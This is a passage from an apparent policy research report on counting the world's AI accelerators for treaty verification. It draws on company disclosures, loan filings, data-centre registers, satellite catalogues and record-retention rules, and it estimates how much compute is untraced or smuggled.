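| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |

CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Almost all of the GPUs must have been H100s or H200s, since Nvidia had barely begun to sell Blackwell chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of its server and the network account for most of the remainder. A calculation from the server's specifications gives a similar figure of 1,454 watts per GPU.

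For 2025 CoreWeave reported its power each quarter but not how many GPUs it had. Its power rose from 360 to 850 megawatts over the year. Epoch AI converts this increase into about 247,000 chips by assuming that CoreWeave bought Nvidia's models in the same mix as other customers outside China and installed them up to three months after the sale. It estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs running at the end of 2025. Including those awaiting installation, the estimate is 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100 equivalents. In one place Epoch AI gives the number awaiting installation as 79,000 GPUs, but its totals imply about 23,000. The 79,000 is probably in H100 equivalents.

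As a check, Epoch AI estimated this fleet's 2025 revenue, assuming rents of $2 an hour per Hopper and $3 per Blackwell, with 80 per cent of the chips in use. The result was $4.9 billion, close to the actual $5.1 billion. This supports the chip count, but with slightly different rents, a noticeably different number of chips would also have matched the revenue.

CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of active power by the end of June 2026, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026). If all 650 megawatts added since December went to Blackwell chips, at 2.1 to 2.3 kilowatts each, the company had installed roughly 300,000 more chips and was running about 800,000. This assumes that "active power" covers only computing equipment. If it also covers cooling, both chip counts would be lower.

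CoreWeave's *1Q26 Results* (2026) reports 49 active data centres and over one gigawatt of active power at the end of March, an average of about 20 megawatts per site. A site of that size could hold around 10,000 B200s. The company's summary gives no addresses or figures for individual sites, so an investigator could confirm that CoreWeave had declared the right total and still not know where to send inspectors.

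Few specialised clouds are this open. Private companies have no prospectus and no quarterly accounts for investors.

### Loan documents and collateral registrations

CoreWeave owed $25.15 billion at the end of March 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). A US company must file its important loan agreements with the stock-market regulator. The public copies contain much less than an inventory of the collateral, even though lenders want to know what it is and where it is.

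CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), dated 15 May, lets a subsidiary, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, borrow up to $3.1 billion. That would buy about 71,000 chips at the $43,400 each that Indosat paid, and the loan covers only part of the purchase. The agreement defines four data-centre sites, but CoreWeave blacked out all four in the public copy, along with the customers, the landlords and the technical adviser. The public copy also omits a schedule of purchase orders listed on the contents page.

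The readable parts show that before CoreWeave can draw money for equipment, a company in its group must normally own it and have taken delivery at or near the data centre. The halls must have power and insurance. The contents page also lists a form for construction and installation reports. The lenders therefore probably receive dated records that tie equipment to a site, and a government could demand these records from them. The guarantors include Canadian subsidiaries, and Canadian lawyers had to provide an opinion, so at least one of the four hidden sites is probably in Canada.

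Nothing in the readable terms shows that the lenders hold a list of serial numbers. They have less need for one because the loan is secured on substantially all the assets of the borrower and its subsidiaries, so they do not have to identify each server.

US collateral registrations are unlikely to fill this gap. A lender protects its claim by filing a financing statement, usually in the state where the borrower is incorporated, which for this borrower is Delaware. Anyone can search these statements by the borrower's name. A statement must name the borrower and the lender and indicate the collateral, for which the words "all assets" are enough. Canadian provinces have similar registers and require serial numbers mainly for vehicles and similar goods. CoreWeave's registrations therefore probably name the subsidiary and the lender but no individual machines. Leasing companies and lenders that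 finance particular machines more often attach a list of models and serial numbers, so smaller owners' registrations may be more useful than CoreWeave's.

An investigator can use loan disclosures to link chip owners to users. Latham & Watkins (2025), the lenders' law firm, announced that CoreWeave had raised $2.6 billion in July 2025 to pay for equipment to serve OpenAI. CoreWeave named CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII as the subsidiary whose assets secure the loan. A CoreWeave loan document reproduced by the data company Boardroom Alpha lists Dell as the maker of the GPU servers and OpenAI as the customer. Investigators could use these names to ask Dell for the servers' serial numbers and delivery addresses.

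### Public registers of data centres

The European Union has the most ambitious register of data centres, though its purpose is to measure energy use. Under rules that the European Commission adopted in March 2024, operators must report each year on any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power. They give its name, owner, operator, location, floor area, electricity and water use, and the amount of heat it reuses. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

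The 500-kilowatt threshold is enough power to run about 340 H100s at 1,472 watts each, so the scheme should cover nearly every cluster of 1,000 H100e or more. It would miss many smaller clusters that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover, since the treaty starts at 16 H100e.

Under the scheme, operators do not report the number or model of the accelerators, or who owns the servers in a building shared by several companies. If Halden Cloud rented space in Sweden for its 4,000 accelerators, the building's operator would file the report, which might not mention Halden. The public sees only totals by country, because the rules keep figures for individual sites confidential.

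EU governments could use the register to identify possible AI data centres by dividing the power demand of each site's computing equipment by its floor area. Racks of AI servers need far more power per square metre than ordinary racks, so a small building with a very large power supply would be a good candidate for inspection. Some efficient ordinary data centres would also stand out.

In the United States, local governments' permit files are the nearest equivalent. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes the address, the owner and the building plans. Operators often install enough backup to cover the site's peak demand, but many of the largest AI data centres now have much less, so their generator total is only a rough guide to the number of chips.

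### Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites

Epoch AI combines permits, company documents and satellite images in a public catalogue of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the catalogue's launch in November 2025 with 13 sites in the United States. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December it covered 96 sites and an estimated 46 per cent. The 90 per cent interval for that estimate is 30 to 79 per cent, so the catalogue could be missing between 21 and 70 per cent of the total.

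The researchers first look for sites in news reports, permits and company announcements, then search satellite images of the area. AI data centres have large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electricity substation nearby. Epoch AI estimates the computing power from the cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

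chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the server and network)

At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers with two large fans each on one building. The model gives them a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. With an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1, the building could supply about 191 megawatts to its machines. That would run about 130,000 H100s, or 114,000 of Google's TPU v7 chips, which have the computing power of roughly 260,000 H100s. The estimate of computing power therefore depends heavily on which chips are inside, which images cannot show. Unless a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from its data on what the owner was buying at the time.

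Estimates of the computing equipment's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

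The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that permits and company publications are not enough on their own and that images add independent verification. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this is not an outside review. The point about independence is still sound, because anyone can buy a new image of a site, even if the company has revised its plans without amending the permit.

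Satellite images also cover places where other records are scarce. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated its computing power at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis and the largest in the catalogue. That would be about 78,000 H100e of Huawei's Ascend chips.

Smaller sites are the main gap. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. CoreWeave's 49 sites averaged about 20 megawatts each. An ordinary office building or warehouse could conceal a smuggler's cluster of 1,000 H100s, which needs about 1.5 megawatts.

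### Owner, operator and user

A rented cluster can involve several companies, and different sources tend to name different ones. For example, the press usually calls the Abilene campus OpenAI's data centre.

| Role at Abilene | Company | Records likely to name it |
|---|---|---|
| owns or co-owns the site | Crusoe and Blue Owl | land records, permits, tax agreements |
| buys the chips and rents them out | Oracle | supplier invoices, Oracle's accounts |
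| uses the chips | OpenAI | cloud contract, public statements |

OpenAI has no ownership stake in the Stargate Abilene site, as far as Epoch AI knows. The site had about a million H100e in November 2026. An investigator who assigned its chips to OpenAI from news reports and to Oracle from Nvidia's sales would count them twice. Epoch AI lists the site under both names, as "OpenAI Stargate Abilene (Oracle)", and counts it once.

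Inspectors would usually need the operator first, because the company that runs the machines from day to day controls access to the building or the servers and keeps the inventory log. The user may know only how much computing power it has rented, and the owner may be a finance subsidiary with no staff on site. At Abilene, Oracle operates the servers as part of its cloud business, but inspectors would also need the site owners to let them in.

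The legal owner of accelerators may not be the company that operates them. CoreWeave's May 2026 agreement allows another party to hold legal title to the equipment under a tax-exemption arrangement, if CoreWeave's group or the lenders' agent has a first claim on it. The other party in such arrangements is often a local development authority. A register of legal owners could therefore list thousands of CoreWeave's accelerators under a county agency that does not operate them.

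Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), which covers ownership only. Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of how much computing power each developer uses, described in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The two datasets cover many of the same chips, so they cannot be added together. An agreement that limited the training of large models would need data on both owners and users, because a developer with no chips of its own could still rent enough to break the limit. Users are harder to identify than owners because cloud companies often keep secret which customer uses which site.

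Companies also rent out computing power across borders, as Oracle does to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly from data centres outside China. Those chips are American when classified by owner, but they count towards the host country when classified by location, and some count as Chinese when classified by user.

Companies that rent chips can later buy their own. Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google through 2025 because Google had only rented them out. Broadcom then reported $21 billion of orders from Anthropic, which had previously rented TPUs from Google, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of supplying one gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt would be about 600,000 TPU v7 chips, or 10 to 20 per cent of that year's output. Continuing to assign all TPUs to Google would credit it with as many as 1.4 million H100e that belong to Anthropic.

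## How long each record survives

Most laws that govern shipments of AI accelerators require companies to keep the related documents for at least five years. But the retention period starts on different dates under different laws, and some of the most useful documents get much less protection.

### What the law requires

| Record | Minimum period | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control records (15 CFR Part 762) | 5 years | the latest of the export, any known re-export, transfer or diversion, and the end of the transaction |
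| US export filings (15 CFR Part 30) | 5 years | date of export |
| US customs entries (19 CFR Part 163) | 5 years | date of entry |
| Packing lists for US imports | 60 days | end of the customs release period |
| Taiwan: papers on strategic high-tech goods | 5 years | not stated |
| Taiwan: accounting documents | 5 years | when the company closes its annual accounts |
| Taiwan: account books and financial statements | 10 years | when the company closes its annual accounts |
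| Singapore: trade documents | 5 years | approval of the customs permit |
| Singapore: company accounting records | 5 years | end of the financial year in which the company completed the transaction |

US export-control rules can require records to be kept the longest after the original sale. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's Part 762, anyone who takes part in an export must keep contracts, correspondence, accounts and other records of it for five years, and a later resale restarts that period if the company knows about it. Suppose an American exporter sold a server of A100s to a reseller in Singapore in June 2020, and the reseller sold it on to Malaysia in March 2023. If the exporter knew of the resale, it must keep its file until March 2028; otherwise its duty ended in June 2025.

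Part 762 mentions serial numbers only for firearms. A company that wrote a chip's serial number on an invoice has to keep the invoice, but the rule does not require it to record the number. Archives of scanned documents must let staff find a transaction by party, country or document number, so someone who has only a serial number might be unable to find the transaction even in a fully compliant archive. The rule exempts warranty certificates and sales summaries from retention.

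Companies that apply for licences through BIS's online system must keep the licence but do not have to keep copies of what they submitted. Inspectors who asked Nvidia for its old applications might find that BIS had the only copy.

These rules mainly concern exports. When a server maker in California sells to a data centre in Texas, the duty to keep records comes mostly from tax law. An American owner needs its purchase records to calculate depreciation, and generally has to keep them until about three years after it sells or scraps the equipment.

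Records of US export filings must be kept for five years from the date of export, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* applies this duty to carriers as well as exporters and their agents. A filer that has lost its copy can ask the Census Bureau for one. Longer periods set by other agencies take precedence. For instance, the Treasury's sanctions office doubled its period from five to ten years in March 2025, which could matter for chips that went to sanctioned companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security made no such change. The retention clause in its *Period of retention*, dated February 2025, has the same wording as the text of August 2026.

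The eCFR's *Record retention period* requires US importers to keep most records of an entry for five years, but it lets them discard the packing list 60 days after the customs release period ends. The packing list is often the document that lists serial numbers. An importer that brought in Blackwell servers in January 2026 could have discarded the packing lists by the summer, though it might have to keep them as export records if it later exported the same servers.

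Singapore Customs' *Retaining your Trade Documents* requires traders to keep packing lists, invoices and air waybills for at least five years. The duty also covers agents who handle goods in transit, so Singapore may have better records of some chips than the country they left or the one they reached. Singapore's Companies Act sets a separate retention period for accounts (LawPlayer, *Companies Act 1967 s 199*), and the country's tax authority sets a third.

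Taiwan's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2023) require documents to be kept for five years but don't specify when that period begins. If it begins at export, Gigabyte must keep its documents until late 2030 for the rack that turned up in Shanghai. Officials can also demand documents about where the goods eventually went, which could help them trace the goods beyond the first sale.

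The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations on Businesses Electronically Processing the Accounting Data* (2019) set retention periods of five years for documents and ten for books when a Taiwanese company keeps its accounts electronically. A server maker's ledger could therefore still show a $3 million payment from a customer years after the invoice listing the model and quantity had been discarded.

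Malaysia and Hong Kong generally require companies to keep accounting and tax records for seven years. Separate rules cover customs documents, and an investigator should check how long those must be kept before relying on a reseller's import file.

### When the duty lapses for each generation

The first shipments of each chip set the earliest dates on which companies could lawfully discard their papers.

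| Chip | First shipped | Export papers | Singapore tax records | Taiwanese accounting documents | Taiwanese account books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | June 2025 | end of 2025 | early 2026 | early 2031 |
| H100 | by October 2022 | October 2027 | end of 2027 | early 2028 | early 2033 |
| H20 | February 2024 | February 2029 | end of 2029 | early 2030 | early 2035 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | late 2024 | late 2029 | end of 2029 | early 2030 | early 2035 |
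| B300 (Blackwell) | mid-2025 | mid-2030 | end of 2030 | early 2031 | early 2036 |

The table is for a company whose financial year is the calendar year and that closes its accounts within a few months of year-end. The Singapore column follows the examples in IRAS's *Record Keeping Requirements*, under which a company keeps its records for 2022 until 31 December 2027. The export column applies if the exporter knew of no later resale.

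The duty to keep export papers ends separately for each shipment, so it takes years to end for a whole generation of chips. By December 2026 companies could have discarded ordinary export papers for A100s shipped up to December 2021. Nvidia made A100s until 2024, so the last of those papers should survive until at least 2029. Hopper chips were still going to China in October 2026, and exporters must keep the papers for those shipments until October 2031.

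The oldest A100s are also missing from the best estimate of the total, because Epoch AI starts its count of Nvidia chips in 2022. Nvidia's sales were much smaller before then. If Nvidia shipped 500,000 A100s in 2020 and 2021, they would equal about 160,000 H100e, or less than 1 per cent of the 20 million that Epoch AI counts up to the end of 2025. The omission matters more for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets a threshold of 16 H100e, or about 50 A100s.

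### Files that survive longer, and files that disappear

The dates in the table are the earliest at which a company may delete its records. No rule in the table requires deletion. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, for example, says a company "may" destroy its accounting vouchers after the period, with the approval of the person in charge. Companies have reasons to keep files longer, since storage is cheap and old sales files help with warranty claims and disputes. Some do delete on schedule, partly because old files can cause trouble in court.

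A US agency can also stop a holder from deleting particular records by asking for them, even informally. The holder may then not destroy them without the agency's written permission, even if they are already more than five years old. Companies involved in the Megaspeed investigation have probably received such requests, so their records may well survive longer than other companies' records.

Small resellers are the most likely to lose their files early. Singapore's tax authority, IRAS, says a former officer must keep a struck-off company's books for at least five years after its dissolution, so closing a company can extend how long its records must be kept. A reseller that bought servers in 2023 and dissolved in 2025 should have books until at least 2030. But if the owners set up the company to smuggle chips, the former officer has good reason to get rid of them. The reseller's supplier,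 bank and freight forwarder would still have their own records. The supplier's records would show only what the reseller bought, so an investigator would need the bank's or the forwarder's to learn where the chips went next.

Mergers do less damage to records, since the buyer normally inherits the files. But the buyer may give both companies' customers new account numbers, and the number on an old order then no longer identifies the customer.

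New software can make a record unreadable even if nobody deletes it. Suppose Halden Cloud's server maker changes its accounting system and transfers only open orders. Halden's old order survives in a backup as 500 units of a product code, but without the list that explains the codes, nobody can tell whether each unit was an eight-chip server or an ordinary one.

Some rules protect records while companies are required to keep them. Part 762 requires digital archives to preserve the first image of each document and to log every later change. The eCFR's *Methods for storage of records* requires importers to keep customs records as originals for the whole retention period. Taiwan requires companies to keep a manual that explains their account codes and data formats, and to hand it over when the responsible staff leave. After five years, a company has much less reason to pay for moving old data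 to a new system.

Public records can disappear too. The warranty database used to identify the maker of the Shanghai rack is free, and its operator could close it at any time. A company can remove an announcement from its website, but its stock-market filings stay on the regulator's site. Researchers also revise their work. Epoch AI has changed past estimates several times, so anyone who copied a figure without noting the date may no longer find it in the current files.

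A data series can end even when every document survives. Nvidia now reports sales by customers' headquarters location instead of billing location, so nobody outside the company can extend the billing-location table beyond July 2025.

### Chips that outlast their paperwork

Epoch AI assumes that accelerators typically last three to six years. Other estimates vary widely, partly because people mean different things by a chip's lifespan. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives a range of one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who said chips running at 60 to 70 per cent of capacity survive one or two years, and three at most. In a December 2025 AFP article carried by SpaceDaily, sceptics estimated two to three years, while Nvidia defended four to six.

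Much of that argument is about money. If chips lose their value after three years, companies that spread the cost over six are overstating their profits. But a baseline depends on whether the chip still exists, and a chip that its first owner replaces after three years may run for several more in someone else's data centre. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports an analyst's view that older chips are still put to good use and lose value fairly slowly.

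The evidence that chips physically last a long time is partly anecdotal. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, notes that Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that Amazon had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last. Still, Amazon's claim would be easy to disprove if it were false, and it is hard to reconcile with a maximum life of three years. Any A100s that Amazon installed in 2020 were more than five years old by then, so a five-year duty to keep their records would already have lapsed.

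Failure rates give a rough idea of how many chips disappear. AFP cites a Meta study that found a rate of 9 per cent a year, while the academic centre in the first section replaced about 0.45 per cent. If every failure removed a chip for good,

share still working after n years = (1 − annual failure rate)^n

After six years, 57 per cent of the chips would remain at Meta's rate and 97 per cent at the academic centre's. Goedecke also mentions an online comment about a university cluster that had more than 80 per cent left after six years.

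About half of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts, a total that includes retired chips, were sold in 2025, so the average chip was probably little more than a year old at the end of that year. At a loss rate of 9 per cent a year, about 2 million H100e would already be gone, three times Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. At 0.45 per cent, the loss would be about 100,000. The higher rate is probably much too high, because some failures can be repaired. But the gap between the two estimates will widen as the chips age, and investigators will need owners' retirement records to narrow it.

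A resold GPU module keeps its serial number and device certificate, but the second owner's invoice may list only "8 × A100", and the manufacturer's warranty file may still list the first owner. Sellers often wipe a server before handing it over, which can erase the logs that show which GPUs it held.

A scrapped chip's serial number stays in the sales files, so on paper the chip looks the same as a diverted one. Recyclers commonly certify destroyed hard drives by serial number, because the drives may hold customers' data. Accelerators lose the data in their memory when the power goes off, so a recycler has less reason to list them individually and may record only the number of servers or their weight. An owner who had sent 50 chips to a smuggler could claim to have scrapped them, and a certificate for two tonnes of mixed equipment would not disprove it.

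If a workshop moves a working GPU from a damaged board to a sound one, the chip keeps its secret key, but the printed serial number probably stays with the old board. An inspector who checks both on the repaired unit would find a mismatch that looks like tampering. The workshop's repair file could explain it, but small workshops may not keep one.

### The sources ranked by durability

| Source, longest-lasting first | How long it lasts | Finest detail |
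|---|---|---|
| Trade statistics and company accounts | indefinitely, if someone archives them | totals for a country or company |
| Government copies of licences, export filings and customs entries | set by each agency's own archive rules | a consignment |
| Taiwanese account books | at least 10 years | a payment or a sale |
| Invoices, contracts and air waybills | usually at least 5 years | an order, sometimes with serial numbers |
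| Warranty and repair files | as long as the company finds them useful | a machine or a chip |
| Packing lists for US imports | 60 days after the release period | a machine or a chip |

Published statistics last longest but contain the least detail about individual chips. In 2040 anyone should still be able to look up the value of the servers that Malaysia imported in 2025, but that figure will not identify any particular server. Some company files can, but companies may discard them at any time.

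The order of the middle rows is less certain. A large server maker may keep its warranty files for 15 years, while a reseller may lose its invoices within months, regardless of legal requirements. Government copies rank high because agencies do not go bankrupt or get bought, though their archive rules can allow them to destroy old files.

A chip's device certificate lasts as long as the chip. An inspector in 2035 could use it to prove that an H100 is genuine, but would still need Nvidia's shipping file to learn which company first received the chip.

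## Fitting the sources together and measuring what is missing

An investigator who has collected accounts, customs entries, licence files and sales records still has no count of the world's accelerators, because some chips appear in several of these records and others in none. Turning the records into a baseline takes six steps:

1. Fix the total that designers have sold, for one date and in one unit.
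2. Add chips that designers have made but not sold, and subtract those that owners have retired.
3. Assign as many of the rest as possible to owners.
4. Divide each owner's chips among countries.
5. Divide each country's chips among sites.
6. Label every entry with the evidence behind it.

The order matters because each step limits the next. Owners together cannot hold more chips than exist, and an owner's sites cannot hold more chips than the owner has.

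The second step changes a total of 20.2 million H100e for the end of 2025 only modestly. Nvidia's reported 700,000 unsold H200s add 0.7 million. That figure is believable because Epoch AI puts Nvidia's inventory at $21 billion, and accounts normally value inventory at cost, which is well below the sale price. Retirements subtract between 0.1 million and 2 million, depending on which failure rate in the previous section is closer to the truth. Between 18.9 million and 20.8 million H100e were therefore in existence.

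The fourth step needs different sources from the third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where chips are located, and notes that American cloud companies often build abroad. Customs records can supply some of the missing locations. Suppose Malaysia's net imports are equivalent to 60,000 H100s, but owners declare a total of 45,000 there. The other 15,000 may belong to someone who declared nothing, or may have left the country under another customs code. In either case, the investigator can ask Malaysian customs about the difference.

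For the last step, five labels are enough.

| Label | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| verified | someone read the serial number from the running machine and found it in the maker's files | no public example |
| documented | an invoice, customs entry or loan filing names the buyer or the place | the GB300 rack in Shanghai |
| disclosed | the owner published a figure | CoreWeave's 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 |
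| estimated | someone calculated the figure from revenue, power or analysts' shares | Microsoft's Nvidia chips |
| remainder | whatever is left after subtraction | "Other" in Epoch AI's data |

### One rack in three files

Most double counting comes from records that describe the same hardware at different stages of assembly. A GB200 is a module with two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 of these modules, or 72 GPUs. For the same rack, the server maker's purchase file might list 36 units, its build file 72 serial numbers and its delivery note one rack. Adding these figures gives 109 accelerators, and converting each to GPUs before adding gives 216, three times the correct count.

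Product names make this harder. A phrase such as "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", Epoch AI's example, usually means 50,000 GPUs, but read literally it could also mean 100,000 GPUs if the units are modules, or 3.6 million if they are racks.

Serial numbers are the best way to merge such records. Without them, an investigator can match records by supplier, model, quantity and approximate date. The record nearest the factory, where fewer companies are involved, is usually the best source for the quantity, and the record nearest the data centre is usually the best source for the location.

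Categories of owner can overlap too. Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" for projects that build up the AI capacity of countries other than the United States, and these made up 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI thinks many of these projects belong to specialised AI clouds, so adding the two groups would count some chips twice. Smuggled chips can also be counted twice, because Nvidia sold them to somebody and they are already in the total. An investigator who adds an estimate of smuggling has to subtract the same amount from another owner.

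### How delivery lags move chips between years

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker. A chip sold in November 2025 might cross a border inside a server in January 2026 and go into use in March. Anyone who compared 2025 sales with 2025 imports would find a shortfall in imports, followed by an unexplained surplus the next year.

Epoch AI spreads each of Nvidia's fiscal quarters evenly across its months, which adds a smaller shift. When sales are rising every month, this places too many chips in November and December and too few in January, so some chips are counted in the earlier year.

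Millions of chips can be sold but not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The evidence on the length of the lag is mixed. CoreWeave reported a lag of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of that year, but it counted from delivery, and Nvidia may have booked the sale earlier.

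A wrong guess about the lag could therefore create a false gap of 4 million H100e or hide a real one. Investigators can reduce this problem by comparing running totals on a single date instead of annual figures, and by counting chips in transit separately.

### Where the 20.2 million are

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the 20.2 million chips into 15.7 million with a known owning company, 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million attributed to other owners. They call these "chips", but the unit is H100 equivalents (H100e), so a million could be 400,000 B200s or more than 6 million H20s. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) compares 5.2 million operational H100e with "20.2 million sold through 2025", which is the same total from the same research group.

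Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle held 71 per cent of all H100e at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million. Adding 0.85 million for CoreWeave and 0.55 million for xAI gives 15.7 million. The chips traced to a company therefore appear to belong to only these seven.

| Holder at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| five hyperscalers | 14.3 | estimated, mostly from revenue shares and suppliers' accounts |
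| CoreWeave | 0.85 | estimated from the power it disclosed |
| xAI | 0.55 | estimated from site data and company statements |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases | 1.12 | estimated for the country as a whole |
| smuggled into China | 0.66 (0.29 to 1.6) | estimated from court cases and press reports |
| everyone else | 2.7 | remainder |

The last two rows divide Koopmanschap and Barten's 3.36 million. The smuggled chips must be part of that group, because the figure for China excludes them and Epoch AI assumes that none were first sold to the seven named companies.

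"Traced" is too strong a word for most of this table, because the largest figures are shares of an estimated total. If that total is 5 per cent too high, Microsoft's and Meta's figures are probably too high as well. Errors for different owners tend to be in the same direction, so they don't cancel out when an investigator adds the rows.

### How large the unaccounted stock is

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million H100e outside the seven companies, leaving an unaccounted stock "on the order of a million". They give no calculation for this estimate, but a rough one is possible.

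Tesla has disclosed 120,000 of the 2.7 million H100e in the last row. Sovereign AI projects may account for about 0.9 million, if Nvidia sold 6 million H100e in 2025 and 15 per cent went to them. Governments usually promote these projects, so their owners should be fairly easy to identify. The remaining 1.7 million or so are with smaller clouds, companies, universities and unknown buyers. If investigators could trace three quarters of these, about 0.4 million would remain untraced. Adding the 0.66 million smuggled gives about 1.1 million, so Koopmanschap and Barten's guess looks reasonable.

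The smuggled part could easily be wrong, however. At the top of Epoch AI's range, it alone would be 1.6 million and the unaccounted stock about 1.8 million. Evidence from the resale market covers less of the trade. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have advertised the same chips.

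Koopmanschap and Barten also use the million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A single site of that size would be about as big as xAI's Colossus 2 and very hard to hide, so the more realistic worry is many smaller sites.

### From owners to sites

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15 per cent for catalogued sites is out of date. It comes from the launch of Epoch AI's catalogue in late 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that 13 American sites held 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100e. The same sites would hold 12 per cent of 20.2 million H100e.

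Cottier's 5.2 million H100e at the end of March 2026 were 26 per cent of the total sold by the end of 2025, the cutoff he used because he assumed a three-month lag after sale. With a six-month lag, the total would be the roughly 16 million sold by September 2025, and the share would rise to about 32 per cent without any more sites being found.

By December 2026 the catalogue, the best public list of sites, covered an estimated 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity running worldwide. Epoch AI puts the computing equipment in its 96 sites at 15.1 gigawatts. At the Abilene campus's density of about 864 H100e per megawatt, the sites would hold about 13 million H100e. Dividing by 0.46 implies about 28 million running worldwide, so about 15 million would be outside the catalogue. Most of those probably have a known owner but no listed address.

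The upper end of Epoch AI's interval for coverage, 79 per cent, seems too high. It would mean that about 16.5 million H100e were running in December 2026, hardly more than in December 2025, unless the catalogued sites hold many more chips than estimated here.

### What a 5 or 10 per cent error could hide

An error in the total is easier to picture as a number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a 10-megawatt site as holding about 10,000 H100e.

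| Total | Error | Missing H100e | Sites of 10,000 | Sites of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.2 million (end of 2025) | 5% | 1.01 million | 101 | 1,010 |
| 20.2 million (end of 2025) | 10% | 2.02 million | 202 | 2,020 |
| about 30 million (mid-2026) | 5% | 1.5 million | 150 | 1,500 |
| about 30 million (mid-2026) | 10% | 3 million | 300 | 3,000 |

The 10-megawatt figure is slightly low. At Abilene's density, 10,000 H100e need 11.6 megawatts, and 10,000 actual H100s need 14.7 megawatts at the rate CoreWeave disclosed. The higher power requirement helps inspectors because a larger power supply and more cooling are easier to see.

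Satellites could probably find many of the 101 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Larger sites are easier to spot mostly because of their cooling. A 10-megawatt site usually needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

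Even at the larger size, the result depends on a single study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out.

The table shows the worst case, in which every missing chip exists and is hidden. But if Epoch AI's total were 5 per cent too high, the unaccounted stock of about a million H100e might not exist, and inspectors could spend years looking for it.

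### How precise a count can be

Researchers in AI safety disagree about how small the error could be. Some expect intelligence agencies to estimate the other side's chip stock to within 5 per cent without much difficulty. They argue that owners will not start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist, and that governments negotiating an agreement will want to prove how many chips they have.

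Sceptics reply that public estimates are much further apart than that. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 50 per cent, and the sceptics doubt that intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. They add that China and the United States might reasonably distrust production records written by each other's chip makers, especially if both sides were in a hurry.

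The estimates for Huawei differ even more if more sources are included. Epoch AI uses 800,000 chips for 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes that number as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates. The US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000.

The gap between the Commerce Department's count and the top of Epoch AI's interval is 470,000 H100e, which is about 2 per cent of the world's stock but 42 per cent of the 1.12 million attributed to China. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. When Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is included, China's stock could be anywhere from 1.4 million to 2.7 million H100e.

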